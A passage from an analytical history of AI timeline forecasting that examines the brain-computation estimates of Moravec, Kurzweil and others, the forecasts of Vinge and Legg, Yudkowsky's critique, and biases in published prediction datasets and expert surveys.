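No Apollo project for AI appeared, and by the end of the 1970s Moravec was allowing about twenty years. He redid the estimate for his book *Mind Children* (1988), starting with the retina because researchers understood it unusually well. Circuits in the retina detect edges and movement, much as robot vision programs do, so he could calculate that a computer would need a billion operations a second to match the retina's output. That was about the speed of a Cray 2, then a leading supercomputer. He then scaled up by the number of neurons to get ten trillion (10¹³) operations a second for the whole brain. His *The Universal Robot* (1991) repeats these figures.

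The year usually attached to this calculation is 2010. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, has an imaginary Moravec predict strong AI for about then in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue with mostly invented speakers. Readers replied with passages from Moravec's actual book, where he wrote that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10¹³ operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. He also wrote of "human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028, and in 1991 he expected robots that could reason like people between 2030 and 2040. The gap between 2010 and 2030 is the time Moravec thought it would take for the same computing power to become ten thousand times cheaper, and does not reflect doubt about the brain.

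Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, set out a revised calculation. The human retina sends its output along a million fibers, each of which reports edges or movement in one patch of the image, and it handles about ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about a hundred computer instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which puts the whole brain at 10¹⁴ instructions a second. This is ten times the 1988 figure because Moravec now scaled up by volume instead of by the number of neurons, and neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

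The retina figure has a fairly solid basis, since Moravec had spent years writing programs that did part of the retina's job. The factor of 100,000 is much shakier. Moravec had to assume that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computing per cubic centimeter as the retina, and that programmers could imitate it just as efficiently. He called this "a risky extrapolation" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. He offered chess as a check. Deep Blue's special chips worked through chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and the machine was about as good as Kasparov. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and one third or one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible. Each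 would have supported a different estimate of the brain's computing power.

Moravec also had evidence that machines' abilities grow with computing power. Vision programs could track a white line at a million instructions a second, complex patches of gray at ten million, and a road at a hundred million. He listed two further stages, up to ten billion instructions a second, based partly on programs that took an hour to do what a robot would need to do in about a second. His data stopped there, four orders of magnitude below his estimate of the brain's computing power.

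Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, which he based on the retina, was compatible with several dates for human-level AI. He wrote in 1998 that the biggest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of the brain and would pass it within a decade. But he didn't expect anyone to tie up a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do, so he chose the 2020s, when he expected that much computing power to cost $1,000. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, he used the same figure of 10¹⁴ instructions per second and expected robots to start rivaling human intelligence by 2050. The choice between 2008, the 2020s and 2050 depended on who would get to use the computers and how long the programming would take.

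The hardware arrived early. Moravec counted several supercomputers that could do more than 10¹³ operations a second by the early 2000s, including one that Virginia Tech built from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, less than he had allowed in 1988. By the end of the decade an expensive desktop machine could match that speed. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, estimated that a PC with two high-end graphics cards could do around 10¹³ operations a second. Human-level AI did not arrive with any of these machines, which refutes the view that enough hardware would produce AI almost by itself. Moravec did not hold that view. He expected robots to pass through stages comparable to reptiles, small mammals and monkeys, each taking about a decade of work on machines that researchers could afford.

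### Kurzweil's larger brain and steeper curve

Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by counting connections instead of scaling up from the retina. He assumed 100 billion neurons, a thousand connections for each, and 200 calculations a second at each connection. This comes to 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, two hundred times Moravec's revised figure. In 2001, according to Yudkowsky's summary, he expected a $1,000 computer to reach this level in 2023. He gave 2029 as the date for a machine that could pass the Turing test, bet on it publicly in 2002, and repeated it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he argued that brain scans would show engineers how to write the software. The bet is still open, and its rules require much longer conversations than the five-minute ones that GPT-4.5 has passed.

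Moravec and Kurzweil both expected sufficiently powerful cheap computers in the 2020s, but their agreement is weak support for that date because their disagreements about the brain and about the future of computers happened to cancel. Kurzweil thought that matching the brain would take two hundred times as much computing power as Moravec did. He reached a similar date by assuming that the growth of computing was itself speeding up, so that the curve bent upward even on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. In 2009, Legg saw some evidence for this acceleration but doubted that it would last much longer.

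Kurzweil also extended the curve well past the crossing point, expecting $1,000 to buy ten billion times the power of a human brain by 2049. Yudkowsky recalls asking him, at a talk in about 2004, why the curve should stay on the same track once machines could do research thousands of times faster than people. Kurzweil replied that the faster research was what would keep it on track. This answer is strange because it requires a huge increase in research to have no effect on the rate of progress. Human engineers working at human speed produced the trend, and there is no obvious reason for it to continue unchanged without them.

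### Why the ranges come out narrow

Suppose today's computers fall short of the computing power AI requires by *G* orders of magnitude and gain *g* orders of magnitude a year. The wait is then *G*/*g* years. If a forecaster's estimate of the requirement is uncertain by *u* orders of magnitude, her range of dates is *u*/*g* years wide.

If computers double in speed every year, they become about a thousand times faster every ten years. A forecaster whose highest estimate of the computing power AI needs is a thousand times her lowest will therefore get dates only ten years apart. One of Yudkowsky's invented speakers defends a much wider range, in which AI is unlikely while the best supercomputers do 10⁷ operations a second and likely to exist once they do 10¹⁹. The higher figure is a trillion times the lower, but the resulting dates are still only forty years apart.

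Moravec reported that computers doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. He also estimated that the personal computers of 1999 had about a millionth of the power they would need to do the job of a human brain. The last column of the table gives the year that gap would close at each rate.

| Time to double | Orders of magnitude gained a year | Range if the requirement is uncertain by 3 orders | Range if uncertain by 12 orders | Year a millionfold gap in 1999 closes |
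|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 0.15 | 20 years | 80 years | 2039 |
| 18 months | 0.20 | 15 years | 60 years | 2029 |
| 12 months | 0.30 | 10 years | 40 years | 2019 |

So even a forecaster who knew the brain's computing power exactly could have been off by twenty years by picking the wrong one of three growth rates, all of which had been right at some point in living memory. Uncertainty about the brain's computing power adds to this error. Between 1974 and 2001, Moravec and Kurzweil published estimates of it ranging from 10¹² to 2 × 10¹⁶, a spread of 4.3 orders of magnitude. Computers would take 14 years to improve by that much at the fastest growth rate and 29 years at the slowest.

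These ranges are narrow because computing power grows quickly, and a forecaster can produce one without knowing anything about minds. A forecaster who allows for a thousandfold error in the computing power AI needs still gets a range about as narrow as the one Simon got by being confident. This is legitimate if AI will arrive when computers pass some fixed level of power, because large errors about that level then change the date only slightly.

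But the calculation leaves out the chance that no fixed level of computing power determines the date. Suppose a forecaster is 70% confident that some fixed level does and, if so, 90% confident that AI will arrive within a certain ten-year range. She should give that range a probability of 63%, plus whatever part of the remaining 30% she assigns to the same years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom seems to have reasoned in roughly this way in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He compared estimates of the brain's processing power and set out a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, but all things considered, he gave it less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

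### Vinge's twenty-five years

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence to be created within thirty years, largely because hardware was steadily improving. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been making similar predictions for thirty years, so he gave specific years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

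Vinge's milestone is higher than human-level AI because it requires an intelligence that surpasses people. It is also broader, since he would have counted a computer network that "woke up", a person closely linked to a computer, or a biologically improved human mind. He didn't attach a probability to the range.

Vinge reported wide disagreement among experts about the brain's computing power. At a 1992 workshop on building thinking machines, a minority put the largest computers of the day within three orders of magnitude of the brain. Most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match it in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case computers might be as much as ten orders of magnitude short. At the rate Moravec gave in 1991, a thousandfold every twenty years, computers would close a gap of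 three orders of magnitude by 2012 and a gap of ten by about 2059. These dates are 47 years apart, almost twice the width of Vinge's range.

Vinge's range assumes that the majority was about right. He treated the pessimists' view as a separate possibility in which the event might never happen. If neurons were as powerful as the pessimists thought, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips. He also thought that developing the software would involve many false starts, and that machines would probably need substantially more power than a brain before anyone got it to work. He therefore had reason to expect a date well after the crossing point, but no way to calculate how long after.

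The event Vinge predicted did not happen before 2005, and his range has four more years to run. As of late 2026, even forecasters with very early dates think AI that surpasses top experts at virtually everything has yet to arrive. Lifland and colleagues give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, so on their view Vinge has a good chance of being right, though in the last few years of a range whose midpoint was 2017. If the event comes in 2031, 38 years after his forecast, he will have missed by a year, and his forecast will still have been far more accurate than any of the dates from the 1950s and 1960s.

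### Legg's distribution

Legg was one of the first people in the field to publish something like a full probability distribution. For ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AI in 2025. In December 2009 he tried to state his beliefs more systematically. His most likely year was still about 2025, but his mean was 2028 because he gave a fair amount of probability to the 2030s. His 90% interval ran from 2018 to 2036.

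At the end of 2011 he left the forecast unchanged and described it as log-normal, assuming that nothing like a nuclear war intervened. In a log-normal distribution the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, so the distribution has a longer tail on the late side. His numbers are fairly consistent with one another. A log-normal curve that starts in 2010, peaks in 2025 and has a mean of 2028 has a median of about 2027. The shortest range containing 90% of the probability runs from about 2018 to 2037.

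Legg started from a graph of the speeds of the world's fastest computers over fifty years on a standard benchmark. He predicted a machine that could do 10¹⁸ operations a second by about 2020, and a machine first reached that speed on the benchmark in 2022. But he concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. He relied on neuroscience for these, because leading researchers had told him that they would understand within ten years how the brain learns from rewards. He thought the cortex would be much harder to understand, but guessed that within ten years machine learning researchers would build something that could do its job. Legg therefore got his eighteen-year interval by judging how fast two fields of research would move, rather than by dividing orders of magnitude by a growth rate.

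Carl Shulman, a researcher who often writes about AI forecasting, objected in the comments to Legg's post. He argued that if people with similar knowledge of AI and neuroscience didn't share the forecast, Legg needed a good explanation of why they were wrong before he could be 90% sure. Shulman named Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, an expert in both subjects, who disagreed strongly. Legg answered that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience with the design of a general AI in mind, and that the few he had asked gave roughly similar dates, though he granted that they were quite likely a biased sample. This explains his confidence, but agreement among a few like-minded people is not much support for a 90% interval.

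Legg was less sure when asked differently. In an interview, he gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, again assuming no global catastrophe. This implies an 80% chance of arrival between 2018 and 2050, a span of 32 years, but his earlier 90% interval was only 18 years wide. A 90% interval should be wider than an 80% interval, so the two forecasts can't both describe the same beliefs. Their medians agree to within about a year, and nearly all the difference is in how late AI might arrive.

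The forecast is holding up well so far. The most likely year has passed, but ten years of the interval remain, and we are close to the median. Someone who adopted Legg's probability curve in 2009 and has since learned only that AI has not arrived would now give about a 13% chance to 2027 and about 80% to the period from 2027 to 2036. Legg has hardly changed his forecast. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he now distinguishes a "minimal" AGI, which can do the mental tasks most people typically do, from a full AGI, which covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. The definition of human-level AI in these chapters lies between the two, so the same forecast could be right under one definition and several years early under another.

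His nearer predictions are also evidence that he understood something. In 2011 he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, all of it learned instead of programmed. DeepMind's Gato came in 2022, about two and a half years late and without hearing. It was a single model that could play video games, describe pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. That is quite good for a prediction made before deep learning became the dominant method in AI.

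### Three quantities and one graph

Yudkowsky wrote his dialogue in response to a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. The report estimated the computing needed for AI from several biological quantities and arrived at a median date of about 2050. His main objection applies equally to Moravec and Kurzweil. He argues that AI will arrive when available computing power reaches the amount needed to build it, and that this amount falls as people learn more about building minds. Forecasters can graph the growth in available power, but they cannot graph the fall in required power because nobody knows how to measure the relevant knowledge or how much computing a given amount of it saves.

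Yudkowsky illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Even if we knew the law was exactly true, we couldn't use it to predict when the world will end, because we don't know today's minimum. He makes a similar point about electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy very differently, and he thinks they use computation just as differently.

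McCarthy (1976) had raised much the same doubt 45 years earlier, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day could produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought that the computers of 1976 could do it if someone programmed them well enough. These opinions are consistent because the first is about what people knew in 1976 and the second is about what they might someday know. Together they put the requirement anywhere from a million operations a second to more than 10¹⁵, with no upper limit. If computing power grows by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, it takes thirty years to get from a million to 10¹⁵. McCarthy did allow that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase Moravec wanted.

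The history of machine learning supports the objection. Moravec asked how much computing power it takes to run a mind. Training a modern system also takes an enormous amount of computing, which researchers came to regard as normal only after deep learning took over. Yudkowsky recalls a contest that Netflix ran to improve its film recommendations. In 2007 the leading entry combined 107 separate models, because nobody yet had a standard way to improve a single model by using much more computing. He thinks Moravec had no way of knowing in 1988 that this would change. By 1998, however, Moravec had foreseen part of it. He suggested that supercomputers with perhaps a thousand times the power of a robot's own computer would learn from large sets of examples, and that manufacturers would copy the results into the robots. At the growth rate he was using, computing power would take ten years to increase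 a thousandfold, but he did not add those years to his dates.

Shulman wrote the first reply under Yudkowsky's dialogue and defended the attention to hardware. Progress in AI has come from computing power, human research and time. Computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude, while human labor applied to AI has grown by only a few. If one input explains most of the progress, computing power is therefore the most likely candidate, especially since many new algorithms became worth inventing only once computers were fast enough to run them. Shulman thought a good forecast should use all three inputs but give hardware the most attention.

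Chess is one of the few fields where researchers have separated the effects of hardware and software. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher in the discussion, reported tests comparing the 1995 computer chess champion with a modern program. Modern software would have let a team win in 1995 with about a fiftieth of the computing, while modern hardware would have made the winning computation more than a thousand times cheaper. By this measure hardware contributed far more. But the result reverses if the target is the standard of play in 2015, because the old program hardly improves beyond a certain point however fast the computer is. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, made the same point against Shulman. She asked whether anyone believed that the classic chess-search method could match AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, with any reasonable amount of extra computing. She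 also noted that research accumulates, so knowledge grows even when the number of researchers stays constant.

Shulman's reply is a good reason to use hardware to explain how fast AI has improved, and to expect more improvement while hardware keeps growing. It gives less support for a particular arrival date, because predicting one also requires knowing how much computing power human-level AI will need, and no graph of hardware growth shows that. This requirement was the weakest part of Moravec's calculation, and the growth of computers since then has not made it any more certain.

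Yudkowsky's doubts about hardware led him to make his own mistake. In 2021 he mostly suspected that scaling up GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, would bring little further improvement. Today's models, built with much more computing power, are far better than GPT-3. They also use newer training methods, so they don't show what more computing power alone would have achieved. Still, people who had followed hardware trends were better prepared for them.

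### Yudkowsky's own dates

Yudkowsky once made this kind of forecast himself. In 1999, as a teenager, he wrote that the most realistic estimate for "seed AI transcendence", meaning an AI that improves itself until it far surpasses people, was 2020. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He gave no range or probabilities, and says almost nobody did at the time. He also had a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005" at a science fiction convention, though this was more a goal than a forecast. The event did not happen in either 2005 or 2020. Yudkowsky now thinks the right answer in 1999 would have been "I don't know".

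By 2021 he considered naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He had avoided turning his intuitions into probabilities because he feared he would end up relying on numbers that were worse than the intuitions. He also thought dwelling on such dates was bad for people's mental health. He admitted that his behavior seemed to imply a median forecast well before 2050, but denied that general doubt about his own judgment should move it later.

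His complaint about wide ranges has some merit, because a forecaster can put a wide range around a badly reasoned median and hardly any outcome will prove her wrong. Yudkowsky credits his younger self with being wrong plainly enough to notice. He also thinks that anyone whose model is good enough to produce a year should be able to make some bold predictions about the near future, a test Legg roughly passed.

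Yudkowsky's refusal to share his probability distribution has the same fault as a very wide range, because nobody can score it. His "well before 2050" will be hard to count as a failure for a long time. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky called hardware-based forecasting a trick that never works but didn't compare it with any alternative. In hindsight, Christiano found Moravec's view more reasonable than the one Yudkowsky held ten years later. This is fair if we compare their dates, since Moravec's 2028 is still possible and Yudkowsky's 2020 is not.

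Yudkowsky advises adopting plans that would work with two years' warning, or perhaps less. He notes that shortly before a major invention, people often declare it fifty years away, while others have spent decades promising it within two years. Plans made for such short notice, like Licklider's proposal for a partnership between people and computers, don't depend on the date. Some decisions do, however, and a student choosing between a six-year doctorate in AI safety and a job she could start next month needs at least a rough probability that AI will arrive before she graduates.

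## What collections of published predictions show

One person's good or bad forecast may be luck. By comparing many forecasts, we can look for habits that forecasters share and that have nothing to do with AI, such as always predicting that it will arrive in the same convenient number of years.

The best-known collection comes from the Singularity Institute, a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature back to 1950. They found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it. Armstrong and Sotala analyzed those 95 in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012).

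### One year for each prediction

The predictions included ranges, medians, and phrases such as "within thirty years". Armstrong reduced each to the single year in which the predictor seemed to expect human-level AI. For a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down. If the predictor had named a year with a 50% chance, he used that year, and if a source reported many experts' opinions, he used the median expert's. Some people had dated only a weaker AI or a superhuman one, and he left those dates unchanged because the two kinds were about equally common. He also had to judge whether "during this century" was a range or a deadline. Armstrong notes in *AI timeline prediction data* that the list includes his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, which he no longer stood by.

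The resulting years varied widely. Gaps of fifty years between two predictions were common, and seven predictions were for dates after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala then calculated how many years ahead each predictor had placed AI. Of the 62 predictions they labeled "expert", 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 "non-expert" ones (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and a graph of their time spans closely resembled the graphs for the other two groups. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise seemed to add nothing, and that recent predictions might well suffer from the same errors as the failed ones. They saw strong grounds for "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" in any timeline forecast.

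The resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence than it seems. A prediction can be counted as failed only after its year has passed, so the fifteen failed predictions could not include a forecast made in 1990 for 2090, however bad it was. Someone who said "twenty years" in 2010 also had very different machines to judge from than someone who said it in 1965, and may still be right even though the earlier forecast was wrong.

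### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts and non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, noticed that the published data had no column for who was an expert (*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, 2016). Eight columns recorded how each predictor had arrived at a date, for example by a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". The "expert authority" column was marked for 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts, and Sotala thought this must be how the mistake had happened.

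"Expert authority" seems to have meant either that an expert gave a date without reasons, or that a non-expert relied on what experts thought. Experts who gave reasons were therefore counted as "non-experts", including Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel, who both worked on AI. Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist whose quotation Minsky denied, counted as an expert. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and Jürgen Schmidhuber appeared in both groups, because each had made at least two predictions that were marked differently. Grace remarks that agreement between two groups is less surprising when they share members, although these repeated entries made up only a little over a tenth of the data.

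So the 34% and the 39% compare dates that rested on authority alone with all the other dates. Their similarity suggests that people gave much the same dates whether or not they offered reasons, but it doesn't show whether experts and laypeople differ. Even with the right labels, the comparison would have been imprecise, because in groups of 62 and 33, chance alone commonly makes such percentages differ by about ten points. AI Impacts points out that if laypeople get their dates from experts, the two groups could agree even if the experts know a great deal.

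The mistake doesn't affect the totals. Of all 95 predictions, 34 put the arrival of AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the predicted dates vary as much as before.

### What the cleaned data show

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* (2015) is an edited version of the same collection. Grace and her colleagues removed duplicates, survey results recorded as single predictions, statements that were not about general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. They also added some predictions that Wang and Potter had missed. The edited version contains 65 predictions.

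AI Impacts also read the statements differently from Armstrong, recording the year by which each one implied that AI was more likely than not to exist. Armstrong's midpoint rule could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although two people using these phrases probably mean much the same thing. AI Impacts' rule treats both as 100 years. Its drawback is that someone who says AI will obviously exist by the year 3000 is recorded as predicting 3000, even if she expects it by 2050. For the same 65 predictions, Armstrong's rule gives a median of 2030 and a mean of 2046, while AI Impacts' rule gives a median of 2037 and a mean of 2067.

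AI Impacts also grouped the predictors by their work into AGI researchers (who tried to build general intelligence directly), other AI researchers, futurists, and everyone else. After Grace found the mistake, Armstrong used these groups to recalculate how far ahead people had predicted AI would arrive. The last two columns of the table show his percentages, which include some predictions from before 2000.

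| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median year, since 2000 | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The groups now differ, with AGI researchers and futurists expecting AI soonest and the "others" expecting it much later. Armstrong still saw a clear tendency to predict AI in 10 to 25 years in every group except the "others", but he called the data incredibly sparse. The 54% represents seven people and the 13% represents one person.

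The eighteen-year gap between the two groups' predictions might mean that AI researchers who work on general intelligence know something their colleagues don't. It might also mean that people who already expect general intelligence soon choose to work on it.

### Who publishes a date

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that the second explanation is probably at least partly right. People's views on AI depend partly on what they know and partly on other things, such as general optimism. Optimists are more likely to enter the field, and the most optimistic of them are more likely to choose AGI. If so, experts as a group would expect AI too soon even if nothing in their training misled them. AI Impacts treats the gaps between the groups as a rough upper limit on this bias, about two decades for AGI researchers compared with other AI researchers. The bias could be smaller,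 because some of the gap may reflect real knowledge the AGI researchers had.

Selection also occurs when people decide whether to share their predictions, as Muehlhauser suspected of the early AI researchers. Publishers may add to this effect, since a book about AI arriving in ten years is easier to sell than one about AI arriving in 150. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of this century. Only the five who expect it before 2050 will mention it. Someone who collects the predictions from all ten books will therefore find a median in the 2020s, although the median of the ten opinions is about 2050.

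Collectors can also bias the data by leaving predictions out. The original data included Kurzweil's bet about the Turing test as a prediction by Kurzweil, but omitted his opponent, Mitchell Kapor, who had bet just as publicly that no machine would pass by 2029. In another case, researchers had apparently asked a group whether AI would come within 70 years, much later, or never. The collection included only the "within 70 years" answers, which produced several predictions of 70 years that reflected the question more than the group's opinion.

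Researchers can estimate the size of the publication bias by comparing volunteered predictions with surveys of similar people, since surveys also reach those who would not have volunteered a prediction. AI Impacts made several such comparisons. In one, the survey's median date was two years earlier than that of the published predictions, and in another it was 23 years later. Overall, AI Impacts estimates that publication bias makes the median date too early by less than a decade. This estimate is very rough, but it suggests that publication bias cannot explain most of the disagreement.

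The collection also draws on a small circle of people. Muehlhauser found that three groups had made about 70% of the 65 predictions. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971. Eighteen came from a close-knit set of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, or who regularly talked with people who did. Another 23 came from interviews by the blogger Alexander Kruel. His interviewees were quite varied, and included Legg and the mathematician Timothy Gowers, but he asked them all much the same questions in 2011 and 2012. Most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website created by MIRI, which also paid for the search. Muehlhauser suspected that searchers with friends in machine learning would have found a rather different set, and he came across several suitable forecasts that were not in the collection.

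Choosing predictions for their interest makes a list better to read but less representative, and hand-picked lists still have this weakness. A LessWrong curator found jessicata's newer list, *2025 in AI predictions*, more interesting than the list on a prediction market, perhaps because of how she had selected the entries.

### Lifetimes, twenty years and thirty years

People who distrust AI forecasts often say that the dates reflect the forecaster's life more than the state of the technology. One version of this criticism comes from a 1993 talk by Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab about people who had publicly predicted that they would be able to copy their minds into computers. Her colleague Brooks recalled that she plotted the predicted dates against the years the predictors would turn seventy, and that the two matched in every case. It looked as if people who hoped the technology would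 save them from death expected it to arrive in time to do so.

Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kevin Kelly (2007) named a law after her and Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed a similar hope about other technologies. The law states that most favorable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. This claim is much weaker than the one Brooks remembered, since a thirty-year-old can satisfy it with any date in the next fifty years. Kelly gathered predictions of the "singularity", the moment when AI surpasses people and remakes the world, and found that half of the predictors expected it within their lifetimes, assuming they all lived to 100.

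Armstrong and Sotala tested the stronger claim. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 (22%) put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before that death to thirty years after it, about 17% would have fallen within five years of it. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a second test, on the cleaned data. If everyone expected AI near the end of their own life, a seventy-year-old would predict a much shorter wait than a thirty-year-old. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero. AI Impacts acknowledges that the law might still hold for mind uploading, because uploading could save a person's life directly, while human-level AI by itself would not.

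Another common complaint is that AI is always fifteen to twenty-five years away. The usual explanation is that this range suits predictors' careers, because the goal is close enough to make their work seem important, but they will have moved on before anyone can prove them wrong. The data partly support the complaint. The most common answer among the 95 predictions was 16 to 25 years, but almost two thirds fell outside that range.

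Platt's law is that "any AI forecast will put strong AI thirty years out", as Scott Alexander (2022) states it in *Biological Anchors*. It is named after the writer Charles Platt, whose complaint about decades of such claims led Vinge to give specific years in 1993. Yudkowsky had used the law in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* against the 2020 report, which had a median of about 2050. Alexander thought this was somewhat unfair and noted that the law isn't exact. Good's 1962 guess was sixteen years ahead, Legg's 2009 median was about eighteen, and one of Moravec's 1988 dates was forty.

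The median wait in AI Impacts' data is thirty years. This is compatible with a peak at around twenty, because a few people gave very distant dates, which raise the median without moving the peak. A critic can therefore find some support for either number, but if both count as confirmation, the rule excludes very little.

### What a constant distance proves

Muehlhauser looked at a chart of all the published predictions and surveys known in 2016 and judged by eye that the median date had moved about one year later each year. The cleaned data fit this reasonably well. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the predicted wait for AI is only 0.13, so later predictors looked about as far ahead as earlier ones. The exception is the six oldest predictions, which all gave waits below the median of thirty years. This would happen by chance about one time in 64.

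The 65 predictions are weak evidence for a habit that lasted for decades, because most of them were made within twenty years of one another. Wang and Potter's search found only three from between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three were based on extrapolating computing power.

Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show that anyone kept postponing AI. The same pattern could arise in a large population where each person believes in a fixed date and never changes their mind, with the dates spread evenly over several centuries. If people publish only when their date is between 10 and 40 years away, predictions published in 1970 will center on 1995 and those published in 2010 on 2035. The distance is 25 years both times because different people are publishing. To tell whether forecasters postponed their dates, one has to follow individuals, as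 we can with Good, whose date moved from 1978 to 1994 in eight years.

It can also be rational to keep predicting that AI is the same number of years away. If AI has about a 3.4% chance of arriving in any year, given that it hasn't arrived already, there is always an even chance that it will arrive within the next twenty years. A forecaster who knew this would correctly give a median of twenty years in 1960, in 1980 and in 2000. If that rate had applied since 1956, the chance that AI would not have arrived by 2026 would be about 9%. With a median wait of thirty years, it would be about 20%. The long wait is therefore evidence against a median forecast of twenty years made in 1956, but it does not refute that forecast.

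Someone who gives a narrow range can't use this defense. The forecaster with the constant hazard rate has a 90% interval of about a year and a half to 86 years. If she had instead been nearly sure that AI would come in 15 to 25 years, she could not honestly give the same range ten years later. People who predict decade after decade that AI is the same number of years away either had wide ranges all along or had narrow ones that turned out to be wrong.

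Muehlhauser suggests that people with no idea how long a technology will take may say 10 to 50 years whatever the truth is. Less than ten may feel too soon because nobody can see a clear path to the technology, and more than fifty may feel overconfident unless they have a specific obstacle in mind. Muehlhauser's own 70% interval in 2016 was roughly 10 to 120 years, which he called unstable and uncertain.

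If he is right, critics who use the pattern to argue that AI must be far off are also making a mistake. A date that people would have given in any case is not evidence that AI is either near or distant. The same reasoning applies to the forecasts of 2026. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey looked 24 years ahead, well within the traditional range. The AI Futures Project's forecast was for the following year, so a habit of saying "twenty years" cannot explain it, though it may be wrong for other reasons.

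### What the midpoints leave out

Armstrong's midpoint rule removed the width of each range, which is the most useful information for judging narrow ranges. Good's 1970 range of 1984 to 2004 becomes 1994, and Vinge's 2005 to 2030 becomes 2017. McCarthy's "five to 500 years", counted from 1977, would become 2229, so the most cautious of the three statements would look like a confident prediction.

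To find out whether forecasters' ranges were too narrow, we would need both ends of each range, the probability the forecaster gave it, and enough ranges whose last year has passed. The spreadsheet records only one year per prediction, so it can show that a predicted year such as 1994 has passed, but not how many stated ranges missed or by how much. More detailed records would have helped only a little, because most of the predictors never gave probabilities. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) describes a similar problem in other fields, where people often stated long-range forecasts too imprecisely for anyone to judge their accuracy.

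Armstrong and Sotala base their call for much more uncertainty on how far forecasters disagreed with one another. But disagreement about the central date does not prove that anyone was overconfident. A person who predicts 2030 and a person who predicts 2080 may each have a range wide enough to include the other's date.

The disagreement limits how narrow the ranges could have been without many of them missing the arrival date. The four groups' medians for predictions since 2000 are 2030, 2033, 2051 and 2101. If each had a ten-year range around it, no arrival date could fall inside more than two of the ranges. One group may still have had good reasons for its dates, but the collection doesn't show which. A reader who doesn't know which group to trust has to allow for all four medians, which span 71 years, or 21 years without the six "others". Even that is too narrow, because the members of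 each group also disagreed among themselves.

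## What surveys of experts show

Surveys also reach people who would never have published a date. In 1972, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated how long it would take to build computers with the intelligence of an adult human. Muehlhauser reports that 27% said within twenty years, 32% said twenty to fifty years, and 42% said more than fifty. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives a finer breakdown taken from the original graph, in which nobody chose five years and one person chose ten. The paper labels these figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people.

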